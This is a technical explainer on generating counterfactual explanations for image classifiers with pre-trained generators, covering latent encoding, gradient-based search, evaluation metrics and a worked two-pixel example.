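# Moving images across a classifier's decision boundary with a pre-trained image generator

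## What does it mean to move an image across a classifier's decision boundary?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest probability is its prediction. To find out which visible features drive that prediction, researchers can alter the picture little by little until the prediction changes, then look at what they had to alter. Many of them use a second network, an image generator, to produce the altered pictures so that each one still looks plausible.

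*Linking in Style* (Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube, 2024) shows such a series with dogs, starting with a pug and ending with a chihuahua. The corner of each frame shows the probability that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, assigns to "chihuahua", and the border colour shows the classifier's top answer. Partway through, the probability jumps and the border changes colour, yet the frames on either side of the jump look the same.

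The decision boundary has no thickness, so with small enough steps, two frames on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily similar. The useful comparison is between the first frame and the first one past the boundary. The differences between them are enough to change this classifier's answer from pug to chihuahua, though the generator may also have altered things that had no effect on the answer.

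A classifier $f$ takes an image $x$, which is a list of numbers (one per pixel and colour channel), and returns probabilities $p_1(x), \dots, p_K(x)$ for $K$ classes. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of images for which those two classes are equally probable and no other class is more probable. A 32 by 32 colour image contains 3,072 numbers, and a 1024 by 1024 one contains more than three million. The boundary is a surface in a space with that many dimensions, so nobody can plot it, but people can cross it somewhere and look at the images along the way. A counterfactual image is a changed version of an image to which the classifier gives a chosen different class, and a trajectory is the ordered series of images that leads to it.

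### How a generator makes pictures

A generator $G$ turns a short list of numbers $z$, called the latent code, into an image $G(z)$. The latent space is the set of all possible codes. Nearby codes usually give similar images, so a small step in the latent space might lengthen an animal's snout or darken its coat.

Almost any random setting of pixels looks like static. The pictures that $G$ can produce fill only a thin, curved part of the space of all possible pixel settings. This part is called the image manifold, and researchers use it as a stand-in for the set of realistic images. *xGEMs* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea in two dimensions instead of thousands. Its "images" are points on a parabola, which a generator traces by varying a single latent number, and a straight line separates two classes. A search over the whole plane can cross the line far from the parabola,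 while a search over the latent number must follow the parabola to where it meets the line. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) describe the same tradeoff in their review of the field, *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*. The path that stays close to the data is longer, but it ends at a point that resembles the classifier's training data.

Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, sort the generators in use into three families.

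A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces pictures from random codes, the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, one pass through the generator turns a code into a picture. A standard GAN has no network for the opposite direction, so starting from a real photograph requires first finding a code from which the generator reproduces it. This step is called encoding or inversion.

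Autoencoders have that second direction built in. An encoder compresses a picture into a latent code, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from it. The variational autoencoder (VAE), the usual choice here, encodes each picture as a probability distribution over codes. It keeps these distributions close to one simple distribution, so that codes drawn from the simple distribution also decode to plausible pictures. The rebuilt picture loses some detail, and *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) points out that this loss can limit the quality of any counterfactual image that passes through the decoder.

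Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Training mixes a picture $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to give $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero as the step number $t$ rises, and the network learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time over many steps. Flow models, which are closely related, learn a velocity that carries noise to a picture along a nearly straight path, without adding randomness on the way. Stable Diffusion, a family of public models that appears often in this literature, runs its steps in the compressed space of an autoencoder and decodes only at the end. In both diffusion and flow models, every partly noised state is a kind of latent code, so a search can intervene at many points.

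### The objective, and what goes wrong with pixels

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. Their example is a refused loan: the applicant earned £30,000, and with £45,000 the bank would have agreed. To find such statements by computer they solve

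$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

where $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the changed one, $y'$ the desired output and $d$ a measure of distance. The first term penalises a result that misses the target and the second penalises distance from the source. In practice they solve for $x'$, raise the weight $\lambda$, and solve again until the output is close enough to $y'$. The procedure is ordinary training turned round. Training holds the data still and adjusts the network's weights, whereas this search holds the weights still and adjusts the data.

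The formula does not require $x'$ to be something that could exist. Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem with a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from only three variables: race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. Race was coded as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. They fixed this by forcing race to 0 and then to 1 and keeping the closer solution. This fix does not work for images, because every pixel can have a valid value while the whole image does not look like anything that could exist.

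With images, the usual result is an adversarial example, an input that the classifier assigns to a different class although people see no relevant change. If $g_i$ is the rate at which the target class's score rises with pixel value $i$, then shifting every pixel value by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score increases it by roughly $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. This sum has thousands or millions of terms, so the score can rise a lot even though no pixel value moves by more than $\varepsilon$. A distance that squares the differences favours spreading the change over many pixels in this way. Distances that favour changing few pixels don't reliably prevent adversarial examples either, since some attacks alter only a single pixel.

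Wachter and colleagues observed that their search for counterfactuals is the same as the search for adversarial examples, and suggested informally that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real ones. They argued that it is at least as important for a solution to come from a possible world as to lie close to the source. They did not think image counterfactuals could be reliable until someone found a better way to characterise the space of real images. Sevellec and colleagues write the missing condition as $q_{y'}(x') \ge \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed threshold. This means that the changed image must not be too improbable among real images of the target class.

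Nobody knows the true distribution $q$, and this is the gap that the generator fills. In place of pixels, the search runs over latent codes. In the version of Joshi and colleagues it looks for the code $z$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x, G(z)) + \lambda\,\ell(f(G(z)), y')$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the generated picture is from the source and $\ell$ how far the classifier's output is from the target. The two aims are those of 2017, but every candidate is now a picture that the generator can draw. The protection is partial. Kirilenko and colleagues note that the optimisation can push $z$ out of the region from which the generator's codes normally come, and there the pictures need not be realistic. A capable generator can also draw faint changes of texture, so a latent search can still end in an adversarial example.

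### Two meanings of "black box"

Papers on this subject call their classifiers black boxes but mean different things by the term. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. ResNet-50 is a black box in the first sense even to someone who has all its weights. In research on attacks, the term describes a person's access to the classifier. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses it only when a person can submit inputs and read outputs but do nothing else.

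A method for black boxes in the first sense may therefore be useless on a black box in the second. Joshi and colleagues have "Black-Box Models" in their subtitle, but their algorithm computes derivatives through the classifier at each step. Wachter and colleagues promise not to open the box, but they used a gradient-based optimiser, and Verma and colleagues list their method among those that need gradients. The loan applicant never has to look inside the box, but whoever runs the computation needs access to the model's gradients.

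Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, use the strict meaning. Their method, TIME, uses only images and the classifier's predictions for them, and they compare it with four earlier image methods that all depend on gradients. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* reports the opposite tendency, that explanation methods often only query the classifier while attacks often assume full access to it. The two observations are compatible because most of the standard test datasets that Verma and colleagues list for counterfactuals are tables of personal or financial data, and only one, the handwritten digits of MNIST, consists of images.

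It is clearer to state what access one has to the classifier. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) does this for attacks, and its terms also apply here.

| Access | What each query returns | What a search can do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Class probabilities and their derivatives | Step straight towards the target class | Joshi and colleagues |
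| Score | Class probabilities only | Compare nearby images, or estimate the derivatives from many queries | Score-based attacks in the scheme of Brendel and colleagues |
| Label | The top answer only | Test on which side of the boundary an image lies, or sort images by predicted class | Jeanneret and colleagues |

The rows differ greatly in how much computation they need. Estimating a gradient by nudging each number up and down takes two queries per number, or 6,144 queries for a single step on a 32-by-32 colour image. With gradient access, one backward pass through the network gives the same information. A generator reduces the difference, because a latent code of, say, 512 numbers needs only 1,024 queries per step, whatever the size of the image.

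Some researchers avoid the problem by running the search on a surrogate, a model trained to imitate the classifier. This can make it unclear which row of the table a method belongs in. In *SCE-LITE-HQ*, Zeid and Bender (2026) refer to black-box predictions and take their gradients from a surrogate that learns to match the original's output probabilities. Building this surrogate takes more than score access, because it also copies the original's architecture, with smoother activation functions, and an outsider would not know that architecture.

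### What stays fixed and what does not

Many earlier methods trained a new generator for each dataset, and some trained one together with the classifier. A fixed generator is trained once, without reference to the classifiers it will later help to examine, and its weights don't change afterwards. One generator can therefore serve many classifiers, which makes them easier to compare. Joshi and colleagues used one latent space to explore two hair-colour classifiers, one of which they had trained on deliberately lopsided data. If the same generator, source picture and search lead to different counterfactuals, the difference must come from the classifiers.

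That inference is cleanest when the method fits nothing to the individual classifier, as in the case of Joshi and colleagues, who only run the search anew for each image. Other methods fit something small:

- Wehrheim and colleagues keep StyleGAN-XL, a GAN that covers all the classes of the ImageNet photo collection, and fit one linear map from the classifier's internal activations to the GAN's latent codes, using 5,000 generated pictures per class.
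- Jeanneret and colleagues keep Stable Diffusion and learn a few text embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a prompt. Some describe the dataset in general and can serve any classifier of those images. Others describe each class as this classifier assigns it, so a new classifier needs new ones. The training takes hours, against days for the methods they compare with.
- Zeid and Bender keep Stable Diffusion 3 for photographs of faces and fit a surrogate for each classifier.

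In these three cases, two classifiers share a generator, but each has its own map, embedding or surrogate. If one of these fits poorly, the result could be mistaken for a difference between the classifiers.

A search that uses a fixed generator is also limited to features that the generator can draw. For microscope images of tissue, Zeid and Bender switched to PathLDM, a diffusion model made for such images. CounterFlow, the method of Sevellec and colleagues, trains a flow model instead of using a fixed generator. The training loss includes the classifier's output, so each new classifier requires new training. Training takes 200,000 steps on MNIST and 400,000 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

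### The usual measures

The flip rate, also called validity or success ratio, is the share of source images for which a method reaches the target class. It depends on how many attempts the method gets. When TIME failed to flip a smile classifier's prediction, for example, Jeanneret and colleagues ran it again with stronger settings, of which they had three.

Closeness means a small distance between the source image and the counterfactual image. Sums of pixel differences are easy to compute but match human perception badly, because shifting an image sideways by one pixel changes almost every pixel value while the image looks the same. LPIPS, a perceptual distance, passes both images through a pre-trained network and compares the internal activations, using weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. Lower values mean the images look more alike.

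An adversarial example does superbly on flip rate and closeness together, which is why papers add a measure of realism. The most common is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It applies to sets of pictures, never to a single one. A pre-trained network turns each picture into a list of features, and the measure compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the generated set with those of a real set:

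$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID indicates more realistic images, but scores are comparable only within one experimental set-up. For the same method, Sevellec and colleagues report an FID between counterfactuals and the source class of about 3,225 on MNIST and 117 on CIFAR-10. We can infer little about quality from this gap because they took the features from a different network for each dataset.

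A method that hardly changes its images can also get a good FID if the real images used for comparison include the source class. Sevellec and colleagues avoid this by comparing only with real images of the target class. In their CIFAR-10 test, a diffusion method called FastDiME reached the target class for only 16% of images, so they warn that its FID reflects general realism more than any change of class. Realism scores are therefore hard to interpret without the flip rate.

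Sparsity means that a counterfactual changes few things. In a table of loan data, one can count the altered columns. For faces, Jeanneret and colleagues list the number of changed attributes, such as glasses or a beard, among the usual measures. Zeid and Bender encode both pictures and use the differences $\Delta$ between the two codes to compute $1-\mathrm{avg}|\Delta|/\max|\Delta|$, which approaches one when a few large differences account for most of the change. On their blond-hair task, all five methods scored between 71 and 73 out of 100, so the measure barely separated them. On tissue images, the scores ranged from about 38 to 66.

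This list doesn't include faithfulness, the degree to which the change shown is the change the classifier responds to. If a generator added lipstick every time it lightened someone's hair, its pictures could flip the classifier's decision, stay close to the source and look realistic, but a viewer couldn't tell whether the classifier had responded to the hair or the lipstick.

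## How is a source image placed in the generator's latent space?

A search that starts from a real photograph first encodes it as a point in the generator's latent space. The image the generator produces from that point is rarely an exact copy. From then on the classifier receives only generated images, so a detail lost at this step is usually missing from every later image.

Encoding looks for the code

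$$z_0=\arg\min_z\ \mathcal{L}(x,G(z))$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ again measures the distance between the source and the generated picture. In practice it mixes several measures. For faces, Bobkov, Titov and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Details*, use

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_2+0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LPIPS}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ID}}+0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

The loss terms penalise pixel differences, perceptual differences, a change of identity as measured by a face-recognition network, and images that a discriminator can distinguish from real ones. None of them involves the classifier being examined, so a latent code can score well on all four even if the classifier's output for the reconstruction differs from its output for the source image.

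### Three routes to a code

Gradient descent can minimise the objective for one image at a time. Each step generates an image from the code, compares it with the source and adjusts the code, and the search usually takes thousands of steps, according to *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022). It needs derivatives only of the generator, so it works even for someone who can see only the classifier's labels. *JoIN* (2023) notes that a bad starting point can leave the search in a local minimum. Bobkov and colleagues point out that the optimised code can also fit the source so tightly that it leaves the region where the generator's codes normally lie, so edits that work on ordinary codes work badly on it.

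A trained encoder replaces the loop with a single pass through a network. Schutte, Moindrot and colleagues (2021), in *Using StyleGAN for Visual Interpretability of Deep Learning Models on Medical Images*, drew random codes, generated a picture from each, and trained a ResNet-50 to recover the code from the picture. The training data needs no labelling because the code for each generated picture is already known, but the encoder is trained without any real images. Another encoder, pSp, is trained by comparing pictures instead of codes. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) explains that its loss also pulls every code towards the average one. This probably helps to keep codes close to those the generator was trained on, but it risks making an unusual image more ordinary.

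The hybrid route takes the encoder's output as the starting point for optimisation. *GAN Inversion* (2021) credits Zhu and colleagues with pioneering it.

On one recent test of real faces, optimisation was no longer more accurate than the best encoders, and it was still much slower. *MambaStyle* (Lopez, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve encoders, which took between 0.02 and 0.28 seconds per image, with an optimisation method called PTI, which took 124 seconds. PTI reached an LPIPS of 0.085 between photograph and reconstruction (lower is better), while the two best encoders reached 0.019 and 0.025.

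PTI also adjusts the generator's weights for each photograph, so a difference between two source images may come from their different versions of the generator. Two classifiers can still share the adjusted generator for one source image.

### Which space to encode in

The twelve encoders differ widely. An older one called e4e scored 0.199 on the same faces, about ten times the distance of the best. Much of the difference comes from where in the generator they put the code. The code can go in several places in StyleGAN, the family of GANs behind most of this work. StyleGAN starts from random numbers, converts them into a second vector with a small mapping network, and feeds that vector to each layer that draws the picture. Diffusion models and diffusion autoencoders add two more options.

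| Space | What the code consists of | Reconstruction | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | The random numbers StyleGAN starts from | Loses much detail | Possible, but less orderly than in W |
| W | The vector that the mapping network produces | Loses fine detail | Easy |
| W+ | A separate W vector for each layer | Better than W, still loses fine detail | Somewhat harder than in W |
| F | The output of an intermediate layer, with W+ vectors for the layers after it | Nearly exact | Poor without an additional trained module |
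| Compressed latent of a diffusion model | A small grid of feature vectors | Close to exact with recent autoencoders | Few simple directions with a visible meaning |
| Diffusion autoencoder | A short vector and a noise map | Nearly exact if both parts are kept | Easy in the vector, hard in the noise map |

The StyleGAN rows differ because their codes differ in size. A W code has 512 numbers, too few to record the weave of a particular straw hat. Its small size also keeps it close to images that the generator draws well, where moving the code in a given direction tends to have a consistent effect. The F code of Bobkov and colleagues includes a block of 512 × 64 × 64 numbers, about 2.1 million. It can record the weave, but it can also hold combinations of values that the generator would never produce by itself.

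Bobkov and colleagues tested their system with a trained module removed. The full system first makes an edit in W+, using e4e, and measures how the edit changes the features at an intermediate layer. The module then transfers that change to the detailed F code. Without the module, LPIPS improved slightly, from 0.019 to 0.016, but the edits stopped working. A reconstruction score alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a code is a good place to start a search.

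With the module in place, edits in F can work almost as well as edits in W+. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) applied the same idea to medical images, with a StyleGAN2 trained on each dataset. They measured pixel accuracy by PSNR, in decibels, where a gain of ten means a tenfold smaller squared error. For brain scans of healthy people, moving from W+ to F raised PSNR from 24.0 to 38.2. The share of edited scans that a separate classifier assigned to the intended class fell from 93.9% to 91.4%. For blood cells, PSNR rose from about 22 to 42 and the edits worked as well as before. However, their edits swap features between two groups of images and don't use a classifier to find the change. A search that follows a classifier's gradients through two million numbers would have far more room to find adversarial examples. If only the classifier's scores were available,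 each step would take more than four million queries.

Latent diffusion models come with an encoder, and current autoencoders reconstruct images very well. Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2026), in *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion*, tested five autoencoders on X-rays, skin photographs, CT scans and heart ultrasound. Reconstruction quality averaged about 34 decibels for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and about 41 for the newer Flux.2. But classifiers trained directly on the latents of the skin photographs had a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) 18 to 28 percentage points lower than classifiers trained on the decoded pictures. Dombrowski and colleagues suspect that the autoencoders spread the relevant features over fine spatial patterns and across channels. If so, a simple step in this space is unlikely to correspond to one visible feature.

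A diffusion model generates the compressed latent from noise, so encoding the image is only the first step. DDIM inversion can recover the noise by running a deterministic sampler backwards, though many counterfactual methods avoid this by adding noise only part of the way. Inversion has also become accurate. *DirectEdit* (2026), a method for flow models, keeps the reconstruction path aligned with the inversion path, so the only remaining error comes from the autoencoder. *SSI-DM* (2026) adds some noise to the image before inverting it and finds that too little leaves artefacts, while too much makes the reconstruction drift away from the source.

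Even an accurate noise map is poorly suited to editing. In *Diffusion Autoencoders*, Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) blended the noise maps of two portraits. The resulting pictures kept the overall composition and background colours but resembled neither person. They therefore trained an encoder that summarises the image in a vector of 512 numbers, and a diffusion decoder that takes both this vector and a noise map. Changing the vector produces a different person, while changing the noise map alters only minor details of hair, skin, eyes and mouth.

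Recovering the noise map makes the reconstruction much more accurate. In *Revisiting Diffusion Autoencoder Training for Image Reconstruction Quality*, Khungurn, Seripanitkarn and colleagues (2025) retrained diffusion autoencoders and used them to reconstruct small photographs of bedrooms. PSNR was 20.3 with the right vector and random noise, and 37.3 when the noise map was instead recovered from the photograph by inversion.

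*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) uses this division for counterfactuals. The vector comes from a frozen image encoder such as CLIP, a public model that links pictures with text. The method changes the vector and keeps the noise map, to preserve the background and texture. This is convenient if the classifier responds to hair colour, but if it responds to fine texture, that texture may be encoded in the noise map, which the edit doesn't change. The resulting pictures could then point to some other feature.

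### How encoding can spoil the explanation

Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the target class, and $z'$ the code at which the search ends. The change from the photograph to the counterfactual image has two parts:

$$p(G(z'))-p(x)=\underbrace{p(G(z'))-p(G(z_0))}_{\text{search}}+\underbrace{p(G(z_0))-p(x)}_{\text{encoding}}$$

Only the change made by the search can explain anything about the classifier's boundary. Suppose a classifier gives a photographed mole a melanoma probability of 0.1 and its slightly smoothed reconstruction 0.6. The image has crossed the boundary before the search begins. A program that compares only the classifier's outputs for the original and final images would count this as a successful flip.

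A reconstruction can also keep its class but lose the detail that the classifier relied on. *DA-VAE* (2026) describes an autoencoder that stores fine detail in separate channels. Setting those channels to zero gave pictures with a plausible structure but soft edges, and details such as faces and text disappeared. If a classifier relied on a printed label in the corner of an X-ray and the reconstruction omitted it, the search could use only the classifier's other cues. The resulting series of images might look convincing but would never show the label.

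To check whether encoding changes the classifier's output, researchers can run the classifier on the photograph and its reconstruction, report both sets of probabilities, and show both pictures next to the counterfactual image. For a whole dataset, they can report how often the top label stays the same after encoding and compute the flip rate over only those images. This takes one extra query per reconstruction. It also works when the classifier returns only labels, although labels can't reveal a change in probability that doesn't cross the decision boundary.

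A low LPIPS or a high PSNR can't replace this check. An adversarial example would score well on both. Both also summarise the whole picture, so a lesion a few pixels wide hardly affects them. Passing the check isn't conclusive either, since the classifier may reach the same answer from different features.

Dombrowski and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how much class information survives reconstruction. They trained one set of classifiers on original medical images and another on reconstructions, and found no significant overall difference in performance. There was at least one exception. MedVAE, an autoencoder made for medical images, reconstructed chest X-rays poorly, at 23.7 decibels, and classifiers trained on those reconstructions reached a balanced accuracy of 0.21, against 0.26 for the originals. Even the good results are weaker evidence than running the finished classifier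 on the reconstruction, because a classifier trained on reconstructions can adapt to the autoencoder's changes. A finished classifier can't adapt, so it may not recognise class information that is still in the image.

### Rare images, and studies that avoid real ones

Reconstruction tends to be worst for images of a kind that was rare in the generator's training data. In faces, the details usually lost are hats, flowers in the hair and heavy make-up. In comparisons by Bobkov and colleagues, most encoders smoothed out a woman's hat. Schutte and colleagues suspect that rarity in the training data also explains why their StyleGAN could not reproduce some tissue images well.

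Medical image collections contain far more examples of some conditions than others. Dombrowski and colleagues note that more than 60% of chest X-ray studies can be labelled "No Finding", while fewer than 0.1% show pneumomediastinum (air in the space between the lungs). A generator trained on such a collection has few examples of the rare condition to learn from, and an encoder that pulls codes towards the average may make a patient's image look more normal. Classifiers also do worse on rare conditions, so encoding often does the most damage to the images that most need an explanation.

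An F code or PTI can restore an unusual detail, such as a strange hat, in the reconstruction. This makes the starting image more accurate, but the search also needs plausible variations, and a generator that can reproduce one strange hat can't necessarily produce them.

Some researchers avoid the problem by starting from generated images, whose latent codes they already know. Wehrheim and colleagues do this because they think current generators can't capture the full diversity of real data. They acknowledge that their method isn't yet readily applicable to real images, and they assume that classifiers use many of the features a GAN can draw. That assumption is reasonable for snouts and ears, and their dog series shows such features changing.

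This approach cannot explain why the classifier gave its answer for a particular patient or photograph. Wehrheim and colleagues also fitted their map from classifier activations to latent codes using only pictures that the classifier got right. This leaves out its mistakes, which are often the cases people most want explained.

Reconstruction error can remain even when the generator made the source image. In this method, the map predicts the latent code for every displayed frame, including the frame for the unchanged activations. That frame closely resembles the source image but isn't identical to it, so the classifier's outputs on the two images still need to be compared.

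## How is the path found when the classifier's gradients are available?

Once the source image $x$ has a latent code $z_0$, gradient descent can carry that code towards one whose picture the classifier $f$ assigns to the target class $y'$. The quantity to reduce is again the distance from the source plus a weighted loss for missing the target:

$$E(z)=d(x,G(z))+\lambda\,\ell(f(G(z)),y')$$

where $d$ is the distance, $\ell$ the loss and $\lambda$ its weight. Each step moves the code a little way downhill:

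$$z_{k+1}=z_k-\eta\,\nabla_z E(z_k)$$

The gradient $\nabla_z E$ gives the rate at which $E$ rises with each number in the code, and the step size $\eta$ sets how far to move. To compute the gradient, the computer generates the image, classifies it, calculates $E$, and passes the derivatives back through the classifier and then the generator.

### What the generator does to the gradient

Let $g$ be the gradient of the classifier's loss $\ell$ with respect to the pixels, which is what an adversarial attack follows. Let $J$ be the generator's Jacobian, a table with a row for each pixel value and a column for each latent number, whose entries give the rate at which one changes with the other. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is $J^{\top}g$. A step of $-\eta J^{\top}g$ in the latent space then changes the picture by approximately

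$$G(z-\eta J^{\top}g)-G(z)\approx-\eta\,JJ^{\top}g$$

A search over pixels would have changed it by $-\eta g$, so the whole difference between the two searches lies in the matrix $JJ^{\top}$.

The matrix $J^{\top}$ removes from the step any pattern of pixel changes that no small change of the code can produce, because it turns that pattern into zero. With a code of 512 numbers and a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels, at most 512 independent patterns remain, out of more than three million.

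The filter also multiplies each pattern it lets through by the square of the generator's sensitivity to that pattern. Suppose the classifier responds equally to hair colour and ear shape, but a unit of movement in the latent space changes the hair ten times as much as the ears. The step then changes the hair a hundred times as much. The pictures along the path therefore depend on the generator's sensitivities as well as the classifier's, even when the method works as intended.

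Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that tested medical autoencoders, derive the same formula in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* and examine when the filter keeps a search close to the data. Their main generator is a normalising flow, an invertible network whose code has as many numbers as the picture, so the filter blocks no direction completely. They prove that for a well-trained flow, the multipliers for directions leading away from the data shrink towards zero as the data lie closer to a thin surface. A similar result holds for autoencoders and GANs, under the stronger assumption that the generator can draw all the data.

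They also tested this on points along a helix in three dimensions, where they could measure the distance from the data exactly. Across 1,000 successful searches of each kind, the median distance was 2.34 for searches over the raw coordinates and 0.01 for searches over the latent code.

The proof covers only steps that lead off the surface, so a search can still move along the surface into a region with no data. In *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) built a curved sheet of points with a hole in the middle and ran latent gradient descent on it with both a VAE and a normalising flow. Neither search avoided the hole, and the flow's paths went straight through it. With photographs, such a path could pass through combinations of features that never occur together in the training data.

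Any processing between the generator and the classifier is also part of the chain. In one test, Dombrowski and colleagues generated faces at 1024 by 1024 pixels and shrank them to 64 by 64 for the classifier. Detail lost in shrinking can't have affected the classifier's output, even if it stands out in the full-size image.

### xGEMs, REVISE and plain descent

xGEMs, the 2018 method of Joshi and colleagues, is an early form of this search. It encodes the source, takes gradient steps on $E$, and returns the picture at which the label switches to the target. The paper prints the update with a plus sign, $z+\eta\nabla_z E$, which would increase both the distance and the classifier's loss. Since the paper defines its result as the minimum of $E$, the sign should be a minus.

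Its successor, REVISE, comes from Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*. The main aim there is recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a better decision, for instance on credit. The search is nearly the same, but $\lambda$ now multiplies the distance:

$$\ell(f(G(z)),y')+\lambda\,d(x,G(z))$$

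A large $\lambda$ therefore favours flipping the class in xGEMs and staying close to the source in REVISE. Both papers report identical results for a hair colour experiment with $\lambda=0.01$, so one of the two formulas probably doesn't match the code. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to try both formulas.

Dombrowski and colleagues drop the distance term. Their method follows the gradient of the target class's probability until that probability passes a threshold, and returns nothing if this doesn't happen within a set number of steps. Only the starting point and the stopping rule keep the result near the source. They describe the method as REVISE with $\lambda$ taken to zero, and they compared the two on a blond-hair classifier using the same generator. A larger $\lambda$ kept the pictures closer to the originals, especially in pixel values, but the search took longer and a separately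 trained classifier was less likely to classify the edited hair as blond. This suggests that penalizing pixel distance limited some of the visible change, so that more of the shift in the first classifier's output came from features peculiar to that classifier.

In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on animal photographs with a StyleGAN2 generator and 500 steps per image. REVISE reached the target class for 98% of the images and plain descent for 92%, but the results they show from both methods include many adversarial examples and visibly distorted pictures. Plain descent took 1.6 minutes per image on one high-end graphics processor.

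### A worked example

A parabola like the one in the xGEMs paper can illustrate each step. Let $G(z)=(z,z^2)$, a "picture" of two pixels, and let the classifier's score be $s=x_1+x_2-2$, which is positive for the target class. On the parabola, the score is $z+z^2-2$ and its slope is $1+2z$. To keep the arithmetic short, this example omits the distance term and changes $z$ by 0.1 times the slope at each step, which raises the score and so lowers the loss $-s$.

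| Step | Code $z$ | Picture $G(z)$ | Score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | (0.500, 0.250) | −1.25 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.700 | (0.700, 0.490) | −0.81 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 0.940 | (0.940, 0.884) | −0.18 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 1.228 | (1.228, 1.508) | +0.74 | – |

The third step overshoots the boundary. Bisection then finds the crossing, using only the label at each midpoint. The midpoint between the last two codes, 1.084, has a positive score, so the crossing lies between 0.94 and 1.084. The next midpoint, 1.012, is also positive, and the one after that, 0.976, is negative. Ten halvings reduce the interval to about 0.0003 around $z=1$, which gives the picture (1, 1).

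The point (1, 1) lies 0.901 from the source. The nearest point anywhere on the boundary is (1.125, 0.875), which is 0.884 away, but the generator can't produce it because an image whose first pixel is 1.125 must have a second pixel of 1.266. A search over pixels that minimises distance would therefore leave the curve. The gap is small here because there are only two pixels.

### The weight, the step size, the start and the stop

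Restoring the distance term, with the squared distance as $d$ and the negative score as $\ell$, shows what $\lambda$ does. The search now settles where the pull towards the source balances the pull towards the target. With $\lambda=1$, it settles at $z\approx0.90$, where the score is still −0.30, so it never crosses the boundary however long it runs. With $\lambda=2$, it would settle at 1.18, well past the boundary. Here $\lambda=4/3$ puts the balance exactly on the boundary, but another source picture would need another value.

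For this reason, many searches change $\lambda$ as they go, as Wachter and colleagues did. When Zaher and colleagues ran REVISE, they applied $\lambda$ to the classifier's term, started it at 0.0001 and multiplied it by five every 50 steps. Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026) report in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* that REVISE tends to stall near decision boundaries, and a balance of this kind could be one cause.

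The distance term can also have little effect on how far the result is from the original. On a table of credit data, the REVISE paper tried weights from 0.00001 to 10. The average distance from the original barely changed, from 3,607.4 to 3,607.5, while the movement in the latent space grew about seventyfold. The likely cause is encoding error. A tiny latent movement can hardly produce a distance of 3,607, so most of that distance was probably there before the search began. If $d$ compares each picture with the original photograph, the early steps may also go into repairing the reconstruction. Measuring the distance from $z_0$ in the latent space instead, as Lenkiewicz and colleagues do in their method PLACE, avoids this because the distance then starts at zero.

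The step size controls how far the search overshoots the boundary. In the worked example, steps a tenth as large take 21 moves to cross and end at $z=1.016$ instead of 1.228. Larger steps save time but may skip a class along the way. When xGEMs turned a handwritten 5 into a 7, the classifier labeled the image an 8 before labeling it a 7. A search with large steps could have missed the 8. A search that stopped at the first change of label would have ended at the 8, which was the wrong class.

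The starting point can decide which part of the boundary the search reaches. The parabola crosses the boundary twice, at $z=1$ and at $z=-2$. At $z=-0.6$ the slope is negative, so a search starting there moves left and ends at the picture (−2, 4), which is 3.90 from its source, although (1, 1) is only 1.72 away. A search starting at exactly $z=-0.5$ doesn't move, because the parabola there runs parallel to the boundary and the filter removes the classifier's whole gradient. So a search can fail even when a counterfactual image exists. An encoding error that shifted a code from −0.49 to −0.51 would send the search to $z=-2$ instead of $z=1$.

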